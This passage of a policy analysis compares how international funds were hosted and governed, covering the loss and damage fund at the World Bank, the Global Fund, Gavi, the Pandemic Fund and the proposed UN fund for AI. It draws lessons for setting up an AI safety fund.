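The Bank's general policy gives an idea of the hosting fee. From July 2023, it planned to charge the secretariats it hosts 17% of their total yearly expenses, according to CIF's *Update on cost recovery options*, a paper from another group of climate funds at the Bank. That total includes the fee, so the charge equals 20.48% of direct expenses such as salaries and travel. The Bank later gave the Adaptation Fund a full rate of 18.35%, so this fund's charge may be somewhat lower. Board members asked whether the method was fair, and the Bank showed them an external review that found it reasonable, according to the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage's *Co-Chairs’ proposal on the operationalization of the Fund* (2024).

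The fund has no meaningful overhead ratio yet, because it has approved no grants. The first four proposals to reach the board carried $6 million in project oversight fees on budgets of $77.4 million, or 7.8%. That is close to the 8.7% the South Centre found at a GEF-run fund.

### Four years without a payment

In April 2025 the board set aside $250 million for a start-up phase, with grants of $5 million to $20 million. It opened the first call for proposals that November, at the climate conference in Brazil. Only ten requests had arrived by early April 2026. By the June 15 deadline, 119 countries had sent 176 requests worth about $2.8 billion, almost 100 of them on the last day, a board member told Dawn (*Frontline communities face longer wait for funds*, 2026).

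In July the secretariat had four proposals ready, from Jamaica, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Haiti. The board postponed its decision to December so that it could compare them with others. It also raised the start-up allocation to $342 million, according to the Fund's *The FRLD Board Concludes Ninth Meeting, Advances Resource Mobilization* (2026). The average request was for $15.9 million, so the allocation would pay for about 21 of the 176 requests.

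Governments had pledged $822 million to the fund, but it could not spend all of it. Donors had signed agreements for only $592 million and paid $456 million of that, according to *From plans to action*, the Loss and Damage Collaboration's account of the board's April 2026 meeting. Some instalments are not due until 2028.

Floods in Nepal in August 2026 killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. The government asked the fund for $20 million on August 31. On October 22 the board held its first extraordinary meeting and set the money aside, its first allocation to any country, according to AFP's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million for Nepal* (2026). The sum is less than 0.5% of Nepal's estimated reconstruction costs, and Nepal still has to submit a full proposal. The board's EU member said the decision set no precedent. Pakistan's member objected to him limiting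 what the fund could learn from the decision.

By early November 2026 the fund had paid out nothing, according to AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026). The board is due to consider its first package of grants in Manila on December 15–18. The board has set aside $92 million for these grants, enough for about six requests of average size.

### What caused the delay

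| Stage | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a home and writing the basic rules | November 2022 to November 2023 | 12 months |
| Appointing the board | December 2023 to April 2024 | 5 months |
| Negotiating contracts with the Bank | May to October 2024 | 6 months |
| Designing the start-up phase | November 2024 to November 2025 | 13 months |
| Waiting for proposals | November 2025 to June 2026 | 7 months |
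| Reviewing them before the first planned approvals | June to December 2026 | 6 months |

If the board approves grants in December, the fund will have taken four years and one month to start up, ten months less than the Green Climate Fund. It saved this time early on. Its first executive director started work two years after the decision in Egypt, whereas the Green Climate Fund took three years to open its secretariat. Developed countries were right that the Bank could provide an office and staff faster, but those were a small part of the work of setting up the fund.

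Hosting clearly caused only the six months of contract talks, and a standalone fund would have spent at least as long finding a city and writing staff rules. Rich countries caused part of the earlier delay by being slow to name their board members, which pushed the board's first meeting back three months (Farand, 2024, *World Bank ready to break new ground*).

The effects of hosting and board disagreement are harder to separate during the thirteen months of design work. Members disagreed about the size of the start-up phase, and several developed countries wanted to reserve half the money for small islands and the least developed countries (Eco-Business, *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund*). The Bank's rules caused a separate dispute in July 2025. The secretariat had used the Bank's lending criteria to decide which governments could receive money directly into their budgets.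 About fifty qualified and more than ninety did not (Palmuu, 2025, *Developing countries assert direct access to Loss and Damage Fund's resources*). In response, the board restated the promise of direct access for all and sent its co-chairs back to negotiate with the Bank.

That dispute continued in 2026. In April the board agreed to spend $7.5 million a year helping countries prepare applications and build their own institutions, with at most $250,000 for each country. *Loss and Damage Fund Board meeting reveals friction over World Bank role* (Hong, 2026) describes how the board could not agree in July on who would sign these small grants. If the trustee signed, the board would first have to declare every recipient's standards equivalent to a development bank's. Richard Sherman, South Africa's member, proposed that the co-chairs sign instead. Members from the European Union and France objected,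 so the board suspended the item.

Hong also reports, from unnamed sources, that the Bank considers the board's test for equivalence too vague. Hong writes for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries and may understate the Bank's case. But the trustee agreement does contain the clause, and the Bank's representatives nodded when Sherman explained its effect. The Bank's terms created the obstacle, and developed-country members then chose to keep it. A standalone fund with the same donors on its board might well have had a similar rule.

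This problem would be worse for an AI safety fund that made small research grants. A university laboratory asking for $250,000 has no reason to match a development bank's rules on procurement or resettlement. The founders could ask the host to accept a lighter test for grants below a certain sum. They would have the most leverage to ask for this before they signed.

Lack of money seems to explain the July postponement better than the hosting arrangement does. The four finished proposals would have used about 30% of the original $250 million while more than 170 others waited. Harjeet Singh, a campaigner for the fund, said the board hesitated to commit that much without seeing the other proposals. Hong heard that developed-country members wanted to wait longer, until the following meeting in March 2027, and that developing countries resisted.

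The fund's purpose was also new, and its members still disagree about it. Co-chair Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez told AFP in November that the fund was not an emergency response fund and was still working out where its help fits between first aid and long-term recovery. An AI safety fund would start with the same problem under any host.

Hosting may cause more delay after grants are approved than it did before approval. The trustee must sign an agreement before it can pay, and it may refuse recipients that haven't passed a test it accepts. Projects run by UN agencies or development banks should meet these requirements most easily. If so, the first payments would go through the institutions that developing countries had hoped to bypass.

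### The decision due in 2028

The Bank's roles as host and trustee end on December 31, 2028, unless it and the board agree otherwise in writing. The co-chairs proposed in 2024 that the board begin a performance review no later than its first meeting of 2027 and report to the parties by the 2028 climate conference, COP33. That meeting is due in Kathmandu on March 17–19, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Climate loss and damage fund moves to consider urgent support for Nepal* (2026).

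The review will have to decide what counts as meeting a condition. The Bank can argue that it has accepted all eleven conditions, and that the board confirmed in 2024 that the Bank could meet them. Developing countries can reply that condition (e) promised direct access for all, and that it has not been met while nobody can use that access. The Loss and Damage Collaboration understands that the board agreed in April 2026 on a process to resolve possible inconsistencies between the contracts and the fund's rules. If that process produces an amendment before the review, the Bank's case for staying will be much stronger.

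The timetable favours keeping the Bank as host. COP33 would normally take place in November 2028, only weeks before the contracts expire. If the parties waited until then to choose independence, they would probably have to extend the hosting while they found a headquarters and hired staff. The current staff are Bank employees, so the new institution would have to rehire or replace them.

Either side can end the hosting early by giving notice at least six months before a climate conference, but the hosting then continues until after the second conference following the notice. Notice given now would end the hosting after COP33, shortly before it expires anyway. The trustee's role can end sooner. If the board gave notice by about May 2027, it could move the money to another trustee after that year's conference and leave the staff at the Bank.

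Moving the money would carry a risk because, when the Bank stops being trustee, any donor may ask for its share of the money the board has not yet allocated. For example, if $100 million were unallocated, a donor that had supplied 20% of all contributions could take back $20 million. Donors who prefer the Bank could threaten to do this in the 2028 negotiations, even though they hold fewer than half the board's seats. The board could reduce the threat by allocating most of its money first.

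The founders of an AI safety fund could avoid both problems by writing two terms into the hosting contract. The first would require a decision on a permanent home at least two years before the contract expires, and the second would transfer contributions automatically to the next trustee. Donors might resist the second term because it would commit their money to an institution that does not yet exist.

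## The Global Fund, Gavi and the Pandemic Fund

Two large health funds have already left their host institutions, a move the loss and damage fund may face in 2028. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria left the World Health Organization (WHO) at the start of 2009. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, left the UN children's agency, UNICEF, the same year. Neither needed a treaty, because each could operate as a foundation under Swiss law. However, governments put the Pandemic Fund inside the World Bank when they created it in 2022.

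### A foundation instead of a treaty

A foundation is a legal body that spends money on a stated purpose and has no owners. Its founders write statutes, appoint a board and register it in one country, whose law then gives it legal personality. They don't need any parliament to ratify it, and they can give votes to companies and charities, which treaty bodies usually admit only as observers.

Immunity is the weak point. In *Privileges and immunities of global public private partnerships*, Aziz (2009) points out, with the Global Fund as the main example, that the usual protections rest on a treaty among states, which fits badly with a fund that also includes charities, companies and individuals.

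Switzerland has filled the gap for funds based there. It signed a headquarters agreement with the Global Fund in December 2004. A later law, the Host State Act, lets the Swiss government give a foundation protections like those of an intergovernmental organisation. Gavi was the first to receive them, in June 2009, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI becomes independent international institution under Swiss Host State Act* (2009). The United States gives the Global Fund similar protections.

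A foundation for AI safety that secured the same two grants of immunity would have protection at its headquarters and in the country with the most leading AI companies. It would have to negotiate immunity in other countries, as the Green Climate Fund does. It would also depend on one host state's goodwill, so the choice of country would matter more than it does for a treaty body. The United States and China might both accept a headquarters in Geneva, but probably not one in the other's capital.

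### How the Global Fund started

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan recommended a global fund in April 2001, and President George W. Bush pledged $200 million the following month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis, and Malaria*. The Global Fund, a foundation, was established at its board's first meeting in January 2002. The board approved the first grants that April, a year after Annan's call, whereas the Green Climate Fund took almost five years.

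Under an agreement signed in May 2002, WHO provided the Global Fund with 33 administrative services, including payroll, recruitment, computing and security. The fund's staff were WHO employees who worked only for the fund. The Global Fund (2008) credited this arrangement with letting it start quickly and pay for life-saving programmes within a year. In practice it was a hosted fund, but it had its own legal personality from the first day, so it didn't have to create a new institution when it left WHO.

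The Global Fund and WHO both understood from the start that the fund, as a separate legal entity, would want to change the arrangement. The secretariat, which they had expected to be small, also grew, and WHO's terms became less attractive. In 2006 WHO told the fund's finance committee that it was not charging for many of its services, and that the yearly charge would rise to about $5 million if the arrangement continued. The estimated charge for 2008 was $2.6 million, so the fund had been getting a considerable discount.

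Control was also a problem. The fund's staff belonged to WHO, so WHO's internal auditors could investigate them. Aidspan's *Investigation of Global Fund Secretariat* reproduces a statement to the fund's board by Kenneth Langford, the head of WHO's oversight office, who reported to WHO's director-general and not to the board. A board that can't decide who investigates its staff doesn't fully control them, though an outside investigator may well be a good safeguard for a young fund. The Global Fund gave a milder explanation for leaving, saying it wanted more flexibility and a culture suited to a financing institution.

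### What it took to leave WHO

The Global Fund's board decided in principle in November 2006 to leave the Administrative Services Agreement, and a year later it set a deadline of December 31, 2008. Four months before the deadline, the fund's inspector general found the exit very risky and the preparations inadequate. The inspector general's *Managing the risks involved in phasing out the Administrative Services Agreement* (2008) describes what the fund had to replace.

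| What WHO supplied | What the fund needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Employment contracts and pay scales | Its own contracts, grades and benefits | Job offers had to go out in mid-October, before the fund had settled the details |
| Membership of the UN pension scheme | A new pension fund | Staff had to keep the value of past contributions |
| Payroll, finance and purchasing software | A new system | The fund had under six months for work that normally takes one to three years |
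| UN travel documents and tax benefits | National passports, visas and a new tax policy | Visas for difficult destinations could take longer |

Some staff had reason not to transfer to the fund. They could instead negotiate a departure or seek the compensation that WHO's rules promised people whose posts were eliminated. A few had lifetime contracts with WHO. The inspector general thought a large loss of staff was unlikely if the offers went out on time.

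WHO unintentionally made the Global Fund's exit harder. It was replacing its own administrative software in 2008 and required the fund to move to the new system for its last few months as a hosted organization. The move froze contracts and spending for several months and took staff away from building the fund's own system. WHO had also offered to keep running the fund's payroll until September 2009. The fund's board accepted the offer in April 2008, in the decision *Transition from Administrative Services* (2008), but in May WHO said it was not technically feasible. The fund still left on schedule.

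The secretariat had estimated in November 2007 that the move would cost $18.4 million. Pensions accounted for $12 million of that, and systems, licences and new policies for the other $6.4 million. The secretariat expected to spend about $5 million a year running the services itself, roughly what WHO had said it would charge. On those estimates, the fund saved no money by becoming independent and paid $18.4 million for control over its own staff and procedures.

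Donors had paid the fund more than $10 billion by July 2008, so it could easily afford the move. The same bill would take 37% of the $50 million a year that Tech Policy Press proposed raising from AI companies, though a smaller staff would cost less to move. An AI safety fund could avoid much of the pension bill by employing people on its own contracts from the start and buying only payroll, office space and software from a host. It could not offer recruits a UN pension, but people leaving AI companies may care less about that than career UN officials do.

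### How Gavi left UNICEF

Gavi grew out of a meeting that the World Bank called in March 1998, when vaccination in poor countries had stalled and manufacturers saw no market there for new vaccines. The alliance held its first formal board meeting in October 1999, and one month later the Gates Foundation signed a five-year grant of $750 million (Klabbers, 2025, *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*).

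UNICEF hosted Gavi's secretariat, but Gavi had no legal personality and so could not receive the grant. A separate American charity held the money, with its own staff and a board of prominent individuals. Gavi's board reviewed each country's proposal and recommended funding, and the charity's board decided whether to release the money.

The two boards began to review this arrangement in November 2006. WHO's *Global health partnerships* (2008) says they complained that people were unsure which board was responsible for a decision, that each body's accountability was in doubt, and that the growing complexity threatened to slow the work. Gavi left UNICEF mainly to bring its programmes and money together, not because of a quarrel. In February 2008 the boards approved the statutes of a Swiss foundation, which replaced UNICEF as the staff's employer in 2009. The Geneva office then had more than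 75 staff, according to Gavi.

WHO wanted legal protection before it would join the board of a foundation under national law. Its lawyers worried that someone might sue WHO over the foundation's spending, that membership might weaken WHO's immunity, and that an official on the board might owe conflicting duties to the foundation and to WHO. The statutes therefore shield board members and their organisations from liability and cover their legal costs. They also preserve each member's immunities and let members refuse decisions that conflict with their organisation's rules. The same clauses could help a national AI safety institute or a UN agency join the board of an AI fund.

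Independence later let Gavi guarantee vaccine purchases in a way that UNICEF, its former host, could not. UNICEF buys vaccines for most of the countries Gavi supports, but its financial rules allow it to sign a long contract only if it already holds all the money, which would have tied up Gavi's cash for years. In 2013 Gavi instead guaranteed an Indian manufacturer a certain volume of purchases, alongside UNICEF's ordinary purchase agreement. The manufacturer offered its five-in-one vaccine at $1.19 a dose, compared with an average of $2.17 the year before. The Gates Foundation had also paid for technical help to the manufacturer, so the guarantee doesn't account for the whole saving.

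An AI safety fund might want to make similar promises, such as a promise to buy a certain number of tamper-proof devices for verifying training runs if a company develops them. It would need its own balance sheet or a host whose rules allow such guarantees.

### Companies, charities and patients on the board

The Global Fund's board has 20 votes, split evenly between two groups. The first group consists of eight donor governments, a private foundation and a company. The second consists of seven developing-country governments, two charities and a representative of people living with the diseases. If the board can't reach consensus, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes in each group. When everyone takes part, that means seven of the ten, so four members of either group can block it. The two charities and the patients' representative need only one government from their group to join them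 in blocking a proposal, which gives them far more influence than observers have.

Gavi's board has 27 votes, and governments hold only ten, split evenly between donors and recipients. UNICEF, WHO and the World Bank have one each. Nine members serve as individuals, a legacy of the old charity's board. The vaccine industry has two seats, one for manufacturers in rich countries and one for those in developing countries.

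Because industry has seats on its board, Gavi had to decide how to handle conflicts of interest. In 2011 the board excluded the manufacturers from a discussion of whether to pay for vaccines against more diseases. They objected that they knew things the board needed, such as how long it would take to start production, and that other members also had money at stake. Klabbers describes the rule that developed from this, under which any member whose organisation might receive money from a decision can join the discussion but can't vote. The rule also covers WHO and UNICEF, even though international agencies had tended to think that only a party making a profit could have a conflict.

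This rule would apply to AI developers much more often. A vaccine company has a direct stake in some of Gavi's decisions, but an AI company would have one in almost any grant for testing or verifying its models, whether or not it received the money. Under a strict version of the rule, a company could speak at every meeting but would rarely vote. That may be right, because the board would get the technical information without letting companies choose their own examiners. Companies that contributed a large share of the money would probably ask for more influence.

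The Global Fund and Gavi both use expert committees to help their boards judge the science. At the Global Fund, an independent Technical Review Panel assesses whether the plan in each funding request is technically sound and likely to work, and the board usually follows its recommendation. Panel members serve as individual experts, not as government representatives. At Gavi, a similar committee considers whether a country can manage the vaccine it has requested.

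An AI safety board with diplomats, companies and charities on it would need a panel of independent reviewers even more than the health funds do. Finding them would be difficult, because many of the people who can judge a verification method work for a leading AI company or may want to. Reviewers could at least disclose their employers and investments, and the panel could exclude them from reviewing proposals that affect those companies.

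### Why the Pandemic Fund went to the World Bank

In October 2021 the leaders of the G20 set up a task force to work out how to finance preparation for future pandemics. WHO and the World Bank estimated that developing countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad. The two organisations also analysed where to put a new fund, and the World Bank's *Establishment of a Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response* (2022) sets out three options.

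The first option was a UN multi-partner trust fund. The paper objected that such funds work largely through UN agencies and have little experience of raising money outside aid budgets. The second was an ordinary World Bank trust fund, either a new one or an existing health emergencies programme that had raised $211 million. The Bank would have made the operational decisions, and in principle only 30% of the contributions could have gone to other organisations. The paper preferred the third option, a financial intermediary fund with its own board, because it could pay many agencies and attract philanthropies.

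The three options did not include a new independent institution, which the paper dismissed briefly on the grounds that it would cost more and add to an already crowded field. Many donors agreed. But the Bank was helping to assess a choice that could make it trustee, host and implementing agency.

Critics of the Pandemic Fund focused on its board. The World Bank's first proposal gave votes to founding donors and made WHO an observer (Transparency International Global Health, *A Scoping Review of Governance Challenges in International Health*, 2022). In *World Bank's commitment to private sector-led development casts doubt on effectiveness* (2022), the Bretton Woods Project expected wealthy countries to fill most of the seats while poorer countries, which had suffered disproportionately from Covid-19, watched. Clark and Pradhan warned in *Here we go again … Pandemic preparedness financing*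 (2022) that shutting out poorer countries and civil society could doom the fund from the start. Their warning carried some weight because Helen Clark had co-chaired an international review of the Covid-19 response.

The Bank's June paper left open whether recipient countries would vote or only observe, depending on how the founders wanted to handle the conflict of interest when a country helps to decide on its own grant. Under Gavi's rule, a member can keep its seat and abstain on its own funding, which offers a way around that problem. The critics won on representation when the fund adopted a governance framework later in 2022 that gave recipient governments as many votes as donor governments.

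| Voting seats | Global Fund | Gavi | Pandemic Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Recipient governments | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Private foundations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Companies | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Charities and affected communities | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| International agencies | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Researchers and independent individuals | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | 21 |

Resolve to Save Lives (2022), a health organisation, objected to the World Bank acting as trustee, secretariat and implementing agency at once, and asked for an independent secretariat, but the Bank kept all three roles. Donors could give up board seats without losing much, whereas moving the secretariat would have meant finding another host or building an office. Critics of an AI safety fund also seem likely to find seats easier to win than an independent secretariat, particularly before the board has met.

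The Pandemic Fund started quickly. Devex's *How a new pandemic preparedness fund at the World Bank could work* reported that the Bank's directors approved it at the end of June 2022, in time for the end of the Bank's financial year, and left much of its governance for later. The new board approved its first grants, worth $338 million, in July 2023, 13 months after the directors' decision and about 21 months after the G20 meeting. The loss and damage fund, also at the Bank, has taken more than four years. The Pandemic Fund paid only through approved agencies with established procedures, so it didn't have to design direct access, and donors had promised about $1 billion before the Bank approved it.

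### A treaty mechanism without a fund

While the Pandemic Fund was getting started, WHO's members were negotiating a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, and amendments to the International Health Regulations, the rules that require countries to detect and report outbreaks. African countries had proposed a financial mechanism under the Regulations, and many developing countries wanted a dedicated fund that answered to the states bound by the new rules. Donors preferred to use existing institutions, including the Pandemic Fund they had just created.

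The compromise was the Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which the amended Regulations established in June 2024. Under Article 44 bis, it studies what countries need, identifies available money, helps countries apply for it and encourages funders to work together. It also tries to raise new money, but the article doesn't require anyone to contribute. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, has authority over it. The Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, uses the same mechanism and gives the agreement's parties authority over its work on the treaty.

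The Pandemic Fund stayed outside this structure. The mechanism can analyse the fund's work and try to coordinate it with other sources, but the fund's board still decides how to spend its money, and the treaty's parties can't direct it. Developing countries gained authority over the mechanism, while the money remained at the World Bank. They already had half the government seats on the fund's board, which may have made the compromise easier to accept.

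The amended Regulations have also progressed faster than the Pandemic Agreement. They took effect in September 2025, without parliamentary ratification, for every country that had not rejected them. The United States was among those that had. The Pandemic Agreement can't open for signature until governments agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that result. Talks in September 2026 made minimal progress, and International Health Policies' *IHP News 898* (2026) reported growing doubt that governments would adopt the annex by their deadline of May 2027. Once open for signature, the agreement will still need 60 ratifications to take effect.

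Negotiators of an AI treaty could easily end up with the same compromise if donors had already set up a fund elsewhere. States that want the treaty's parties to control the money would therefore have good reason to object early to a supposedly temporary fund at the World Bank, or to insist that the fund's board follow the parties' guidance once the treaty takes effect.

### Running costs

Gavi's administrative costs fell from a peak of 13% of the money it paid out to about 6% in 2008, its last year with UNICEF. The consulting firm CEPA's *Second GAVI Evaluation* (2010) projected about the same for 2009 and 2010, so the change of legal form was not expected to make Gavi noticeably more expensive. This ratio divides costs by payments instead of approvals, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 4.0% at the Green Climate Fund or the 8.4% at the Adaptation Fund.

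Gavi's accounts left out the time that WHO, UNICEF and World Bank staff spent on its committees and working groups. WHO's low charges to the Global Fund similarly kept some costs out of that fund's accounts. A fund that relies on partners can look cheap because its partners pay for some of its work.

The Global Fund's overhead ratio is probably far below 14%. Donors pledged $12.64 billion for its current funding round, and the board has allocated $10.78 billion to countries and an initial $260 million to other programmes. The remaining $1.6 billion has to cover three years of running costs, pledges that donors fail to pay and anything else. Even if running costs took all of it, the ratio would be about 14%.

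The Pandemic Fund has less money to spread its costs over. Each $10 million of yearly running costs would add 3 percentage points to its overhead ratio, measured against the $338 million of grants in its first round.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Official aid fell by 23% in 2025, the largest drop on record, according to International Health Policies. If independence protected a fund's income, the Global Fund and Gavi should have kept more of their income than funds housed inside other institutions.

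Recent funding rounds give no sign that donors spare a fund from cuts because it has its own legal personality. The Global Fund asked for $18 billion and fell 30% short, as Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*. It raised $12.64 billion, about a fifth less than the $15.7 billion in the previous round. Gavi ended up about $2 billion short of its $11.9 billion goal after the United States announced in June 2025 that it would stop funding the alliance. Pledges to the Global Environment Facility, which the World Bank hosts, fell by about 15% from one round to the next. The comparison is crude because the rounds cover different years and causes.

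Charities on the board didn't make up the difference either. The Gates Foundation had committed $4.1 billion to Gavi by June 2022 and remained one of its largest donors, but no foundation can replace several governments at once. An AI safety fund could also raise money from AI companies, whose spending has been growing while aid budgets shrink. That income would be steadier only while the industry kept growing and the companies kept agreeing to pay.

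Independence did affect who decided what to cut. Gavi reduced its staff by almost a third, from 643 to 440, and cut its support to WHO and UNICEF, as Health Policy Watch reported in *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF*. Gavi would have found it much harder to cut UNICEF's money while UNICEF employed Gavi's staff. The Global Fund's board also chose its own reductions, and 61 of the fund's disease programmes in 35 countries are due to move from grants to domestic funding.

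A shared board may also protect individual countries from a single donor. In 2026 Namibia refused an American demand to share health data, and the United States said it would phase out its own HIV funding there after 2027. It could not end Namibia's funding from the Global Fund without the support of other donors and developing countries. Large donors can still influence an independent fund. In October 2026 the Global Fund's board chose Mark Dybul, who had led the fund from 2013 to 2017, as its next executive director. Sassmannshausen's sources said the US administration strongly backed him.

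Falling budgets have also revived the argument that there are too many funds. In September 2026 an expert panel of the Accra Reset, an initiative on countries' control of their own health systems, proposed consolidating the Global Fund, Gavi, the Pandemic Fund and two others. The Global Fund and Gavi are Swiss foundations, and their boards would have to agree to end their separate existence. The Pandemic Fund is not a separate legal entity, so its board and the World Bank could close it and transfer its work much more easily.

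## The proposed United Nations Global Fund for AI

Since 2025, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has been asking governments and companies to pay for a global fund for AI. He wants about $3 billion, mainly for computing power, data and training in poorer countries. Safety would get a small part at most. No donor has publicly committed to the fund. The plan still matters for AI safety because governments that had just paid for one UN fund for AI might rather add safety work to it than create a second. The safety work would then come under the first fund's host and rules.

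### From an advisory report to a $3 billion target

The idea came from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts who began advising the UN in October 2023. They served in a personal capacity, and their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents a majority consensus, so it did not bind any government. The group wanted the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving countries in every region enough skill and equipment to adapt AI models to local needs.

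Governments were more cautious. In September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on technology. In its *Objective 5.9*, they asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options that take the experts' idea into account and complement the UN's existing funds, but they didn't endorse a fund. He delivered the options in July 2025 in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*.

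That September, Guterres promised to consult governments and possible funders (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*). At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set the target at $3 billion, the top of the range in his own report. UN Geneva's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* quotes him as calling this less than 1% of a single tech company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion.

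On July 17, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He may have sent them to governments since then. On November 23, he told the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados that he had proposed the fund, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). But the summit brought no sign of a host or any money. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported that the target was still about $3 billion in initial commitments and that the closing declaration named no donors. The July 2025 report is therefore still the best guide to how the fund would work.

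Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), which is awkward for the fund because he is its most visible backer. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, call this a critical moment for AI governance. By comparison, the Pandemic Fund had promises of about $1 billion before the World Bank approved it.

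### Skills and computers before safety

The 2025 report sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet, few experts and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 4 countries build their own large models. The fund would start with tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1. It would pay for a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and participation in international work on AI. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

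Safety is a minor part of the plan. The minimum capacity should allow "safe experimentation", and trained officials should be able to write rules based on risk. The plan doesn't mention research on making advanced models safer or independent testing of the leading companies' systems. In his September 2025 speech, Guterres listed safety standards last among the things the financing options would cover, after computing power, data, research, education and training.

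Guterres's emphasis may have shifted a little since. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* reports that in Bridgetown he presented the fund as a way to build the skills and institutions countries need to oversee AI. But he was speaking at a safety summit, and even that summit's final appeal asked for investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models.

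Some capacity-building work would make AI safer. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in Bridgetown that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in one of those languages, and only testers who speak that language would find out. A fund for poorer countries could train and equip those testers, who are unlikely to come from the cities where the leading AI companies are based.

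The fund would do much less for the universities in Nairobi and Montreal that want $10 million to verify companies' safety tests. Montreal's team would get nothing because Canada is one of the richest countries. Nairobi's chances are also doubtful, because the report expects the first recipients to be mostly least developed, landlocked or small island countries, and Kenya is none of these.

### A committee, expert panels and an end date

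The report proposes a pooled fund on the model of the UN's multi-partner trust funds, but it leaves many of the details open.

| Part of the fund | What the 2025 report proposes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the money | "A relevant administrative agent" | Which institution |
| Choosing grants | A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including beneficiaries | The number of seats and the voting rule |
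| Judging proposals | Independent technical panels | Who appoints them, and whether the committee must follow their advice |
| Hearing smaller donors and civil society | An advisory group | How much influence it has |
| Running the fund | No separate provision | Who employs the staff |
| Closing the fund | A limited life, with goals and an exit strategy | How long it lasts |

Smaller donors would speak through the advisory group, so the donors on the steering committee would presumably be the large ones. Without a voting rule, it is impossible to tell whether these donors could outvote recipients, which donors cannot do at the Adaptation Fund, or whether each side could block the other.

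The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions and spend it over two to four years. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. Dividing the fund equally among them would give each about $11 million to $33 million. That could equip a national AI centre and train its staff, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a data centre. Grants could depend on results, a practice borrowed from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

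A fixed life makes sense for this purpose because a country that reaches tier 1 can start to look for development loans. It would work poorly for a safety fund because each new generation of AI models needs new tests. A fund that closed after four years would leave its evaluators without money just as their methods went out of date.

The plan's protection against commercial influence is weak. Under the plan, civil society and small donors should be able to give their views without an "undue preponderance of commercial interests", and the fund should publish contributions and decisions. But the report also suggests that companies provide services such as computing credits at cost or below the market price, in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. A ministry that had built its systems on one company's cheap credits would be in a poor position to criticise that company's safety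 record. The founders of a safety fund would need a firmer rule, such as a ban on grants that use a donor's products to evaluate that donor.

### A UN account or a World Bank account

The report does not name a host for the fund. It calls the UN system "uniquely positioned" to play a key role, and it describes an administrative agent and steering committee, which points to a UN trust fund. But it also mentions opportunities to work with development banks on the fund's "governance and operation", so the World Bank or a regional bank could run part of it. One of its case studies suggests adapting the Global Fund's board, with balanced representation and an independent review panel. The Global Fund is a Swiss foundation, so the report contains elements of at least two quite different placements.

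The plans for raising money complicate the choice of where to place the fund. One option is to issue AI development bonds, modelled on the bonds that pay for some of Gavi's vaccines. Donor countries sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, so the money is available at once. These bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in their first five years. The pledges also outlast most governments, which would help a safety fund a great deal. But a UN trust fund has no legal personality, so it could not borrow in its own name. The report suggests that a separate institution could receive the proceeds instead, and governments would then have to decide where to place that institution too.

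The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, part of the UN Secretariat, led the work on the report. That office would be an obvious candidate to run a UN-hosted fund, so it had an interest in where the fund was placed, much as the World Bank did when it helped assess where to put the Pandemic Fund. Leaving the host open may have been a courtesy to possible donors, who would probably have strong views about it.

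The report also proposes a platform where funders would share plans and avoid duplicating projects. The platform would not finance anything itself, and each funder would keep control of its own money. It resembles the Coordinating Financial Mechanism that developing countries accepted in the pandemic talks. It would be far cheaper than the fund, so it may be set up even if donors don't come forward to finance the fund.

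### The Digital Cooperation Fund

The UN already has a small multi-partner trust fund that supports work on AI governance, and the larger fund might look similar. A multi-partner trust fund is essentially a shared account overseen by a steering committee. Donors sign agreements with the administrative agent, usually an office that UNDP runs for the whole UN system. The committee chooses projects, and the agent transfers the money to the UN organisations that carry them out. Each organisation spends its share under its own rules and is accountable for it. One of them usually supplies the secretariat, so the founders do not have to write staff rules or negotiate immunities.

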